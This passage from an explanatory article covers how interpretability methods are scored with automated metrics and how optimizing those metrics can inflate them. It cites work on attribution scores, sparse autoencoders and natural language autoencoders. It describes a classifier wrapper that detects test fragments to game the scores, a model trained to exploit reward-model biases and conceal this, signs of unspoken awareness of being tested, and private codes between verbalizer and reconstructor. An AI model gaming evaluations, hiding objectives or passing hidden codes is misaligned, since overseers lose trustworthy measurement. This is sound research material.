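# Selecting and Validating Interpretability Methods with Related Automated Scores

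## How interpretability methods are built and scored

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model. A language model uses millions or billions of numbers learned from data to turn text into a prediction, such as the next word or a label. Nobody can tell why the model gave a particular answer just by looking at those numbers. An interpretability method produces an explanation that a person can read, such as a list of the words that mattered for an answer or an English description of what one internal part responds to.

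Researchers have no known correct answers about the inside of a real language model against which to check an interpretability method. Asking people to judge which of two versions of a method is better is slow when the method produces millions of explanations, so researchers mostly use automated scores. Such a score is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. Researchers tend to use the same scores to develop a method and then, in the paper, as evidence that it works.

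### Ranking the words of an input

Feature attribution, the older of the two families of methods discussed here, explains a single answer by giving every word of the input an importance value and highlighting the top few. LIME, a widely used attribution method, computes these values by running the model on many altered copies of the text and fitting a simple model to the changes in its output.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark built from seven text datasets, proposed two scores for such highlights. Comprehensiveness is the model's confidence in its answer on the full text minus its confidence in that answer after the highlighted words are removed. Sufficiency is the confidence on the full text minus the confidence on the highlighted words alone.

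Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, use a short movie review as their example: "I like this movie. The acting is great." The model labels it positive with confidence 0.7. Suppose the method highlights "like" and "great". Without the highlighted words the confidence drops to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Suppose also that the model, shown only "like great", is 0.65 confident. Sufficiency is then 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05. A high comprehensiveness suggests that the model needed those words, and a low sufficiency suggests that they were nearly enough by themselves. (Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, which makes the same result −0.05 in their tables.)

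Both scores depend on how many words the method is allowed to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues either set this number to the average length of human highlights in each dataset or averaged the scores over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

### Rewriting a model's activations

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the broader goal of listing the concepts that a model uses internally. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. Single entries in that list, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite the whole list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary.

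In the standard design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an encoder and a decoder do this in two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the original list of activations, and the W and b terms are learned weights. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, one item of the dictionary, and it fires on a token when its value there is above zero. The decoder adds up the firing latents to get x̂, an approximate copy of x. Dictionaries can be very large. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

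Reconstruction error and sparsity measure how well an SAE does this job. Reconstruction error is the squared difference between x and x̂. If x is (3, 1, 2) and the SAE returns (2.8, 1.1, 2), the error is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.05. Sparsity, written L0, is the number of latents that fire on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Lowering L0 tends to raise the error, because an SAE that can use more latents can copy x more closely. The baseline design balances the two by penalizing large latent values, and the builder has to tune the strength of the penalty. The TopK design that Gao and colleagues favor keeps only the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the builder picks L0 directly.

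Neither number measures whether a latent means anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could copy its input perfectly and still have no interesting structure. To find out what a latent responds to, someone has to look at where it fires and describe the pattern.

### Describing a latent and testing the description

Language models now write most descriptions of neurons and SAE latents. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced the procedure for neurons, using GPT-4 to explain those in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Other researchers applied it to SAEs later that year. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) then scaled it up to millions of latents and added ways of scoring the descriptions that take less compute.

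Paulo and colleagues first run a sample of 10 million tokens through the model and its SAE and record where every latent fires. In an invented example, latent 4,107 fires on "delayed" in a sentence about a train, "cancelled" in one about a flight and "late" in one about a bus. An explainer, in their case the language model Llama 3.1 70B, then receives 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed. It is prompted to write a short description of the pattern, and for this latent it might write "words for delays in public transport". A scorer, which is another language model or another copy of the same one, then gets the description and a new set of snippets and predicts where the latent fires. The autointerpretability score, which has several versions, measures how well those predictions match the record.

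Bills and colleagues used simulation. The scorer predicts a strength for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between real activations a and predicted activations p:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

where ā and p̄ are the averages. For one test sentence the numbers might look like this:

| Token | The | train | was | delayed | by | snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
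| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows average 2. The numerator is 56 and the two sums in the denominator are 56 and 80, so r = 56 / √(56 × 80) ≈ 0.84. The scorer identified the main word, missed "snow" and scored "train" slightly too high. A real test pools the tokens from all its snippets before computing r. Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves r unchanged, so only the pattern of the predictions matters.

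Most latents fire so rarely that a small random sample of text would contain hardly any strong examples. The usual test therefore mixes snippets where the latent fires most strongly with random ones. With this mix, simulation penalizes overly broad descriptions too little, a problem that EleutherAI, the research group behind the Paulo pipeline, discussed in a July 2024 post. If the explainer had written "words about delay" for latent 4,107, the scorer would wrongly mark "she delayed her answer", but the description's score would hardly drop in a test with few such sentences.

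Detection and fuzzing turn the description into a yes-or-no test. In detection, the scorer reads a whole snippet and answers whether the latent fires anywhere in it. Accuracy alone would mislead here, because the two classes of snippet often differ in size. EleutherAI used 50 activating snippets and 20 non-activating ones per latent, so a scorer that always said yes would be right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two classes:

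balanced accuracy = ½ (share of activating items answered yes + share of other items answered no)

The scorer that labels every snippet as activating now gets ½(1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as guessing. One that correctly labels 40 of the 50 activating snippets and 14 of the 20 others gets ½(0.8 + 0.7) = 0.75.

In fuzzing, the scorer sees snippets with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In "The train was delayed", for example, it should accept a mark on "delayed" and reject one on "The". If the scorer accepts 45 of 50 correctly marked snippets and rejects 14 of 20 wrongly marked ones, the fuzzing score is ½(0.9 + 0.7) = 0.80. Some papers instead summarize the same answers as the area under a curve (AUC), so scores from two papers may not be directly comparable.

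The different versions can give very different scores to the same description. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a latent was described as firing on web addresses with query parameters. The description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required recognizing whether the marked text was a link, while simulation required predicting which parts of the link activated the latent.

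### Where scores guide the builder

The builder of a method makes many choices before publishing it, and a score can inform nearly all of them. Paulo and colleagues found that randomly assigned descriptions had a median score of 0.51 on both the fuzzing and detection tests, which can be compared with the figures in the table.

| Choice | Score that can guide it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SAE architecture | Reconstruction error at equal L0 | Gao and colleagues: TopK beat the baseline design |
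| Sparsity level | Reconstruction error, or how easily simple patterns explain the latents | Gao and colleagues: a higher L0 made token-pattern explanations worse |
| Number of latents | Fuzzing | Paulo and colleagues: 0.73 with 16,000 latents, 0.76 with 131,000 |
| Explainer model | Fuzzing | Paulo and colleagues: 0.70 with Llama 8B, 0.76 with Llama 70B |
| Explainer prompt | Detection | Paulo and colleagues: 0.74 without step-by-step reasoning, 0.73 with it |
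| Which snippets the explainer sees | Fuzzing | Paulo and colleagues: 0.73 with only the strongest, 0.77 with a spread of strengths |
| How many snippets it sees | Fuzzing | Paulo and colleagues: 0.73 with 10, 0.76 with 40, 0.75 with 60 |
| Which latents to show readers | Any autointerpretability score | Paulo and colleagues: filter out latents whose descriptions score badly |

Most of these steps shift scores by only a few hundredths each, but there are many of them, and some that seem routine matter more than SAE design. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of snippets, the explainer and the wording of the explanation on two language models. Together, these choices affected scores more than SAE architecture did on all four metrics. For simulation on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59%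 of the variance and architecture for less than 7%.

This especially affects the last row of the table. On three of the four metrics, the ten best-scoring latents under one random draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance, or less. The top ten latents shown in a paper may therefore have been selected by chance.

### The selection loop

The builder of an interpretability method uses a selection score to choose its settings and a reporting score as evidence of the finished method's quality. If the two scores are the same, or share errors, the builder has closed a selection loop. The danger is shared bias, an error that raises both scores without improving the explanations.

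Interpretability methods have been optimized against automated scores for as long as the scores have existed. Besides explaining neurons, Bills and colleagues looked for directions, or weighted mixtures of neurons, that would be easier to explain. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes the procedure as writing an explanation for a random direction, adjusting the direction to raise its simulation score, and repeating. In the layer chosen for comparison, the resulting directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for ordinary neurons. The optimized directions may well be easier to understand, but the difference in scores does not show how much easier, because the procedure was designed to raise their scores.

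A selection score and a reporting score can depend on each other in three ways. The simplest is that both use the same test items. If a builder tries twenty equally good prompts on the same 200 snippets, the results will differ by luck, and the highest-scoring prompt will look better than it is. Giving the explainer and the scorer different snippets does not fix this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote each description from five text fragments, and GPT-3.5 was tested on ten others. This stops a description from scoring well merely by listing its source examples. But a builder who reruns the test for each new setting and keeps the best one has still used those ten fragments to choose.

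Two scores can also be related because they come from the same model, or from two models with similar biases. EleutherAI used Llama-3 70B as both explainer and scorer in most of its experiments. If that model interprets a certain vague phrase more generously than a person would, prompts that produce the phrase will win the selection and score well again on new snippets, because the same model is scoring them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) guards against much of this by taking its explanation and evaluation snippets from separate articles and having two models from different companies, Qwen and Mistral, test each other's descriptions. The two models may still share some biases from similar training text.

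The remaining kind of dependence, a shared definition of quality, can persist even with fresh items and a fresh scorer. For example, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researchers considered many measures of SAE quality and kept three that tracked evaluation loss, which is reconstruction error plus a sparsity term. They then used these measures to compare SAE variants, most of which their inventors had promoted for a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and concluded that the new variants beat the standard design. They explained that they chose the measures this way because earlier experiments had led them to strongly believe that lower loss means better features. The choice was sensible if that belief was correct, but the comparison could not test it.

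Feature attribution has the same problem in a less obvious form. LIME finds important words by altering the text and observing how the model's output changes, and comprehensiveness is measured in a similar way, by deleting the words a method ranks as important. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that LIME scored well above attention weights on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). But attention weights agreed better with the words that people had highlighted, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280, which was barely above the 0.259 of a random ranking. Human highlights aren't a definitive standard either, since a model may rely on words that no person would pick, but LIME's lead was on a score that defines importance in nearly the same way LIME does.

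Researchers have drawn three conclusions about automated scores. The first is that a score is worth optimizing if it takes little compute and roughly tracks quality, as EleutherAI proposed when it suggested that explainers could "hill-climb" one. The second is that optimizing a score destroys its value as evidence, a pattern known as Goodhart's law, which Hsia and colleagues saw in comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The third is that a method should be judged by its usefulness on practical tasks, which fits Gao and colleagues' view that the purpose of an SAE is to find features useful for applications.

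## The case for optimizing the score

Nobody can check all the explanations for a large SAE by hand. At one minute per latent, one person working full-time would need about 133 years to check the 16 million latents in the SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4's activations. Researchers therefore have to judge most explanations with an automated score, and they must decide how directly to optimize for it.

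Researchers already optimize for scores, but slowly. They invent a method from an intuition about what makes a word or a latent important, compute its score, and publish it if it beats the older methods. After some years, the methods in common use are the ones that score well. Searching directly for the highest-scoring explanation does the same job faster and more openly, provided the score measures what people mean by a good explanation. If it doesn't, high scores weren't evidence for the older methods either.

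### Searching for the best explanation

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, made this argument for feature attribution. Computing comprehensiveness or sufficiency takes only the input, the explanation and the model. An explainer has the input and the model too, so it can score any number of candidate explanations before it returns one. (Accuracy tests of a classifier are different, because the classifier never gets the correct labels.) An explanation e* solves a metric m on an input x if

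m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every possible explanation e

and Zhou and Shah call a metric solvable if a search can find such an explanation.

Occlusion, an older method, already gets the best possible result on two metrics. It sets a word's importance to the change in the model's output when that word alone is deleted. One common metric counts how often deleting the top-ranked word flips the model's decision. The other measures the rank correlation between the importance values and the effects of deleting each word singly, which for occlusion is exactly 1. Anyone who equates either metric with quality therefore has no reason to use another method. Zhou and Shah admit that one could also blame the metrics. In "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", for example, deleting any one adjective changes little, although together they decide the label.

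They therefore aimed at comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the most widely used pair, and averaged each over every cut-off from no words to all of them. Their target is the first score minus the second. The confidence on the full text cancels out, which leaves

Δ = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(top l words alone) − f(text without the top l words)], for l = 0 to L

where L is the number of words and f is the model's confidence in its answer. A ranking does well if its first words support the answer by themselves and the remaining words don't.

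Δ depends only on how the words are ranked, but a sentence of 19 words, the average length in the data, has about 10¹⁷ possible rankings. Beam search avoids trying them all. It tries every word in first place, keeps the best few partial rankings, tries each remaining word in the next place, and repeats until all the words are ranked.

For the invented review "truly great film", the model is 0.85 confident on "great" alone and 0.55 on "truly film", so putting "great" first contributes 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30, more than either other word would. For second place, "truly" contributes 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and "film" contributes 0.88 − 0.60 = 0.28. The search therefore returns "great, truly, film". The terms for no words and for all words cancel each other, so Δ = (0.30 + 0.40)/4 = 0.175.

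Zhou and Shah ran the search on a movie-review classifier, keeping 100 partial rankings at each step, and it averaged a score of 0.720. LIME, the best of five existing methods, scored 0.649, and a random ranking scored 0.006. The search took 4.4 seconds, slightly less than LIME's 4.8. A version that kept only one partial ranking scored 0.697 in 0.4 seconds.

### Checking the search on other measures

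Beating LIME on the target metric only shows that the search works. Optimizing a metric can make it a less reliable measure of quality (Goodhart's law), and Hsia and colleagues later found ways to inflate both components of the target metric. Zhou and Shah tested for this problem by scoring every method on four metrics that the search had not targeted.

The search did well on three of the metrics. Deleting words in the order it ranked them flipped the model's decision after 25.2% of the words, the best result of any method (LIME needed 28.1%). Deleting only the top word flipped the decision 25.0% of the time, close to LIME's 25.5% and occlusion's 26.4%. The search's correlation with the effects of single deletions was 0.438, below LIME's 0.527 but above those of the three other methods that don't solve that metric.

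A random ranking scored highest on the fourth metric, at 0.599, against 0.423 for the search and 0.342 for LIME. This metric puts the words back one at a time, from least to most important, and gives a higher score when confidence rises steadily. Zhou and Shah conclude that it has a fundamental flaw. A likely reason is that the lowest-ranked words in a positive review are often the negative ones, so under a good ranking confidence falls before it rises. They are probably right, but this is a problem for the argument for optimizing the score, because a researcher who picked this metric as the target could not have discovered the flaw from the target score.

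The search might also exploit flukes, such as a word that matters only in one odd fragment of the sentence. Zhou and Shah added random noise to the rankings, which should greatly lower a score that depends on such flukes. The search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than other methods' did but was still the highest at the largest noise level.

All of these metrics measure how the same model responds when words are deleted, so they could share errors with the target. Zhou and Shah ran a more independent test using ground truth. They gave movie reviews random labels, so that the original text did not predict the label. They then planted cues for both labels in half of the set-ups and for only one label in the other half, and trained a new model. The cue was a single word ("terrible" or "excellent"), a whole sentence ("Not worth the money!"), or a set of replacements, such as turning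 every article into "a" for one label and "the" for the other. The table gives precision, the share of cue words that each method ranked at the top. SHAP, another popular attribution method, averages a word's effect over many partial versions of the text.

| Planted cue | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, both labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| One word, one label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
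| Sentence, both labels | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Sentence, one label | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Replacements, both labels | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Replacements, one label | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

Beam search and LIME tie at 0.79 when averaged over the six rows. Optimizing the target score did no harm here, but beam search's lead on that score did not transfer either. Beam search won clearly only when a sentence was planted under one label, which Zhou and Shah attribute to how closely that set-up matches the way the target scores work. Removing the planted sentence removes all the evidence, which leads to a high comprehensiveness score. When the cue is a word replacement, deleting "the" does not produce the "a" that would point to the other label, so a search based on deletion misses part of the cue.

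Zhou and Shah draw a more general conclusion, which they call the duality of definition and evaluation. Every metric defines an explainer, namely the one that returns the metric's highest-scoring explanation. Every explainer d also defines a metric, for example

m(x, e) = −‖e − d(x)‖

which is the negative distance between an explanation and the one that d would give. On this metric d is perfect. Nobody would be impressed if LIME won a contest for resembling LIME, yet researchers do treat a win on comprehensiveness as evidence, and the two cases differ only in which concept people are used to calling an evaluation.

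The duality removes one objection to optimizing the score, because there is no special class of evaluations that a builder must not optimize. It also makes a high score less meaningful, since the score now shows only that a method agrees with a certain definition of importance. Zhou and Shah recognize this and recommend judging explanations by whether they make a measurable difference in practice, but they still advise practitioners to use the beam search.

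### Training an explainer on a score

Beam search starts over on every input and can only rank words. To get high-scoring explanations in English, researchers have trained language models to write them.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce built an early system, presented in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the fine-tuned explainer that wrote them. The explainer has only 8 billion parameters, which made it cheap enough to run on a whole model, and its descriptions matched a human expert's on automated metrics. That result is good evidence that automation can replace expert labor if the metrics are sound, but it doesn't test whether they are.

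Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) go further and use a score as the training signal (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, May 2026). An NLA describes the whole activation at one token, rather than what a neuron or latent responds to across many texts.

The system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer gets a fixed prompt with one special slot, into which the researchers insert the activation h in place of a word. It then writes an explanation z, a few short paragraphs of English. The activation reconstructor, a copy with its later layers cut off, reads only z and outputs a guess at h. Training tries to minimize the squared error of that guess:

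loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The idea is that a text from which one can rebuild the activation must contain much of what the activation contains.

Training from scratch failed because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets and lists the features a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

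Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward, then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of activations from the model and have the verbalizer write several explanations for each.
2. Adjust the reconstructor to lower its error on these explanations.
3. Adjust the verbalizer toward the explanations that gave the lowest error.

The reward in the last step is the negative reconstruction error (on a logarithmic scale in Anthropic's runs). A penalty for drifting too far from the starting verbalizer keeps the text fluent.

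The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures progress. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.40 and the NLA's error is 0.12, the FVE is 1 − 0.12/0.40 = 0.70. Initial supervised training typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward doesn't require explanations to be true or even readable. Optimists hope that training will produce such explanations anyway, because describing an activation is a good way to transmit it. This depends heavily on the supervised start. In early experiments without it, some runs degenerated into garbled text while their FVE rose.

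### How Anthropic evaluated the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved. Their main evidence is a set of five prediction tasks, in which a grader reads the explanations and answers questions with known answers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes one of these tasks. The model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square always marks either the correct option or an incorrect one, and the explanations should reveal which.

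Scores on all five tasks rose during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though some gains were small. On text classification, Opus 4.6's NLA went from 83% to 86%. The training reward never used the answers, so the improvement did transfer, but only to tasks closely related to the training objective. The same facts about a text help to rebuild an activation and to answer questions about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a language model with the full text would probably do well on every task, so the tasks can rank NLAs against each other but can't establish that an NLA reveals more than the text does.

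The paper's other evaluations differ widely in how far they depend on the training objective.

| Evaluation | What decided the result | Independence from reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Five prediction tasks | A language-model grader, checked against known answers | Moderate: facts about the text help with both |
| Rewording explanations to expose hidden codes | The change in FVE | None: the reconstructor supplies the score |
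| Deleting single claims | The change in reconstruction error | None, for the same reason |
| Agreement with SAE latents | An automated comparison | Moderate: SAEs also learn by reconstruction |
| Writing quality | An automated grade | High |
| Accuracy of claims about the text | Claude Haiku 4.5, reading the text | High |
| Editing an explanation to change behavior | The model's own output | Moderate: the reconstructor converts the edit into an activation |
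| Unspoken awareness of being tested | A language-model grader | High, but the model's true belief is unknown |
| Auditing benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6, using a fixed rubric | High: the researchers knew the hidden objective |

The editing experiments are more persuasive than the table may suggest. Opus 4.6 tends to complete a couplet about grabbing a carrot with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit words in that explanation to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the new line rhymed with the mouse version. In a second experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty", and the model switched from even to odd numbers far more often than it did with a random change. The edit never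 mentioned odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making a word it contained more likely.

To measure awareness of being tested, the grader read explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any explanation referred to a test. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. It flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested and fell when they weakened it. It fell or stayed level when they made the prompts more realistic. The size of the rate means little because flagging a response on any one of 50 tokens is an arbitrary rule.

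The auditing benchmark comes closest to practical use. Its target was a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models (the models that grade answers during training) and to conceal this. The target had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 such biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the target with various tools. It succeeded if its report established that the target had knowledge of these biases as a documented phenomenon. According to the technology site Noqta, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, against less than 3% for the baselines. SAEs did not reliably help. NLAs didn't help either when the agent could search only the pretraining text, where a plain search found the invented documents almost at once.

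These win rates are low, but the task is hard and the comparison measures something very different from the reconstruction score. Two decisions may have inflated the NLA's results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an earlier rubric to credit evidence from a model's internals, after finding that the old one undervalued it. They also applied the NLA to a layer where previous research had found a representation of reward-model bias. NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the answer might well have picked the wrong layer.

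The paper reports that explanations often contain invented details, which it calls confabulation. For a text on Korean historical records, one explanation cited a chronicle that the text never names. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred over several neighboring tokens was more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while writing quality steadily declined. The researchers advise reading explanations for their themes and confirming any conclusion with other methods.

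In another experiment in the paper, the researchers took verbalizers from different stages of training and taught them to answer questions about activations. The version with no reinforcement learning sometimes beat the later ones, which suggests that more optimization isn't always better.

### Tests by later studies

Verbalizers pick up information that the text does not state. Several groups have tested this with "taboo" models, which are fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers, without retraining, to twelve such models. The explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) verbalized the difference between a taboo model's activations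 and the original model's, and recovered the word for most models. Reinforcement learning on such differences improved recovery even on taboo models not used in training.

A verbalizer might still guess the word from the hints. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues raised this problem for earlier verbalizers in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They trained a separate model to recover the input text from an activation, then answered the questions from the recovered text alone. This matched verbalization on half of the tasks. A good score on those tasks is therefore not evidence that a method reads anything beyond the input text.

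Bazzani and Mossing built tests that try to avoid this, using the small model Qwen3-8B. Mossing works at Anthropic and helped write the original paper, so the tests are not fully independent. They asked Qwen to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations than when it read the text itself. Its activations evidently contained information that it could not report.

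Bazzani and Mossing also tracked a wider set of evaluations through training, averaging results over 12 runs. Scores on every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 rounds. After that, recovery of taboo words and detection of injected concepts kept improving for most of training. But explanations became worse at revealing how Qwen solved math problems and when a book was written, even as the reconstruction reward kept rising. They suggest that text useful for reconstruction crowds out text useful for auditing.

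Another of their tests was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and results barely changed with longer training or a better NLA design. They point to a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and other activation-based tools did not help predict whether editing the prompt would change a model's behavior. The activations may not contain much information about what the model would have done given a different prompt.

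The reconstruction score has a more basic limit. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that it checks whether a text is sufficient to identify an activation, and that an incorrect description can do that. For example, someone at a party can identify the right person from a description that gets the person's job wrong.

Experiments support this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language-model judge that saw only the explanation picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the explanations. One explanation gave three different real names for a singer, Kristopher Ellis,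 Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, when the text said Di'Jonn Grizzell. The claims were checked only against the text, so a correct report of something the model had inferred beyond it could have counted as an error, but that doesn't explain the three wrong names.

When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as FVE rose. Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat on its Claude models, so the trend may depend on the model or the grader. A July 2026 study by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, which Lek and colleagues cite, also found that claims became less plausible during training. NLAs with different starting points reached similar reconstruction scores but differed in how plausible their explanations were, so a builder who selects by reconstruction could not tell the better NLA from the worse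 one.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much the score depends on single claims by changing one specific claim at a time in a released NLA's explanations and checking whether reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, although overall reconstruction was good. The test misses many cases, detecting a topic only 28% of the time in a control where the activation was known to encode it. But even multiplying the 2% by four to correct for this would leave more than 90% of claims with no visible effect on the score.

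In small synthetic models, where he knew the content of every activation, Dingeto found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five standard runs. A false word reliably stood for something else, as if the verbalizer wrote "red" for every blue box and the reconstructor had learned to read it as blue. With a reconstructor that had not trained alongside the verbalizer, these words lost most of their effect, while true claims kept theirs. Anthropic's rewording tests found little sign of hidden codes, but they might miss this kind, since a French translation of "red" still means red. Nobody has shown such codes in a full-size NLA.

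Supporters of optimization can answer that these are faults of one score and that a better score would fix them. But adding a reward for truth is difficult. When Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward true claims and penalize false ones throughout training, false claims became rarer, but apparently because the explanations became vaguer. Using the same reward for fifty rounds at the end of training made claims more accurate with little loss elsewhere. Dingeto rewarded claims for their effect on reconstruction. The reward rose, but the results of his separate audit did not improve.

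Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction score itself. Under squared error, the best guess depends only on the average of the activations that fit an explanation. Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but it gets no extra reward because left and right average to zero, just as all four do. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and rewards text that helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to infer that the activation points right. Compared with their standard NLAs, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims from 84% to 72% on Qwen, from 78% to 61% on Gemma and from 81% to 73% on Apertus, with about the same average gain in usefulness during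 training.

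## The case that optimizing a score makes it uninformative

Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A school judged by its exam results can raise them by teaching better or by drilling pupils on old exam papers, and the results alone won't show which it did. An interpretability score has the same weakness if a builder can raise it without improving the explanations. Hsia and colleagues showed that a builder can improve comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing the explanations.

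### A wrapper that recognizes the test

Both scores depend on the model's confidence on texts that nobody would write, either a few highlighted words or a review with those words removed. Such fragments are easy to tell apart from whole texts. Hsia and colleagues exploited this by putting a wrapper around an ordinary text classifier. The wrapper's main part is a case detector, a second language model that they trained to recognize whether an input is a whole text, the highlighted words alone, or the text without those words. If the input is a fragment, the detector also predicts which label the classifier gave to the whole text.

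The wrapper's response depends on the case:

- It passes a whole text to the original classifier and returns the classifier's answer.
- For the highlighted words of a text labeled positive, it reports 100% confidence in "positive".
- For the remaining words of that text, it reports 0% confidence in "positive".

The classifier labels the earlier review "I like this movie. The acting is great." positive with confidence 0.7. Comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. Sufficiency, in the version where higher is better, rises from −0.05 to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. These are the highest scores possible for any model that is 0.7 confident on the whole text.

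The table shows results on movie reviews, with the top 10% of words highlighted. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, tracks how sensitive the output is to each word as the word's internal representation grows from zero to its actual value.

| Highlights | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
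| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The predictions and highlights on whole reviews stayed the same, and the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 92.4. On two other datasets F1 fell by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector misclassified some whole texts as fragments. Comprehensiveness could rise the most because the original classifier's confidence still averaged 77.7% after the highlighted words were removed. The wrapper lowered this average to 1.6%.

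Random highlights on the wrapped model scored 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 on the original one. Hsia and colleagues report the same scores for random highlights on a second dataset, BoolQ, so one of the two sets may be a copying error. Attention weights also replaced LIME as the top-scoring method, although neither method had changed. The wrapped model's scores depend largely on how well the detector works, and it was right 85% of the time with random highlights and 91% to 94% with the others.

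### Passing the answer in code

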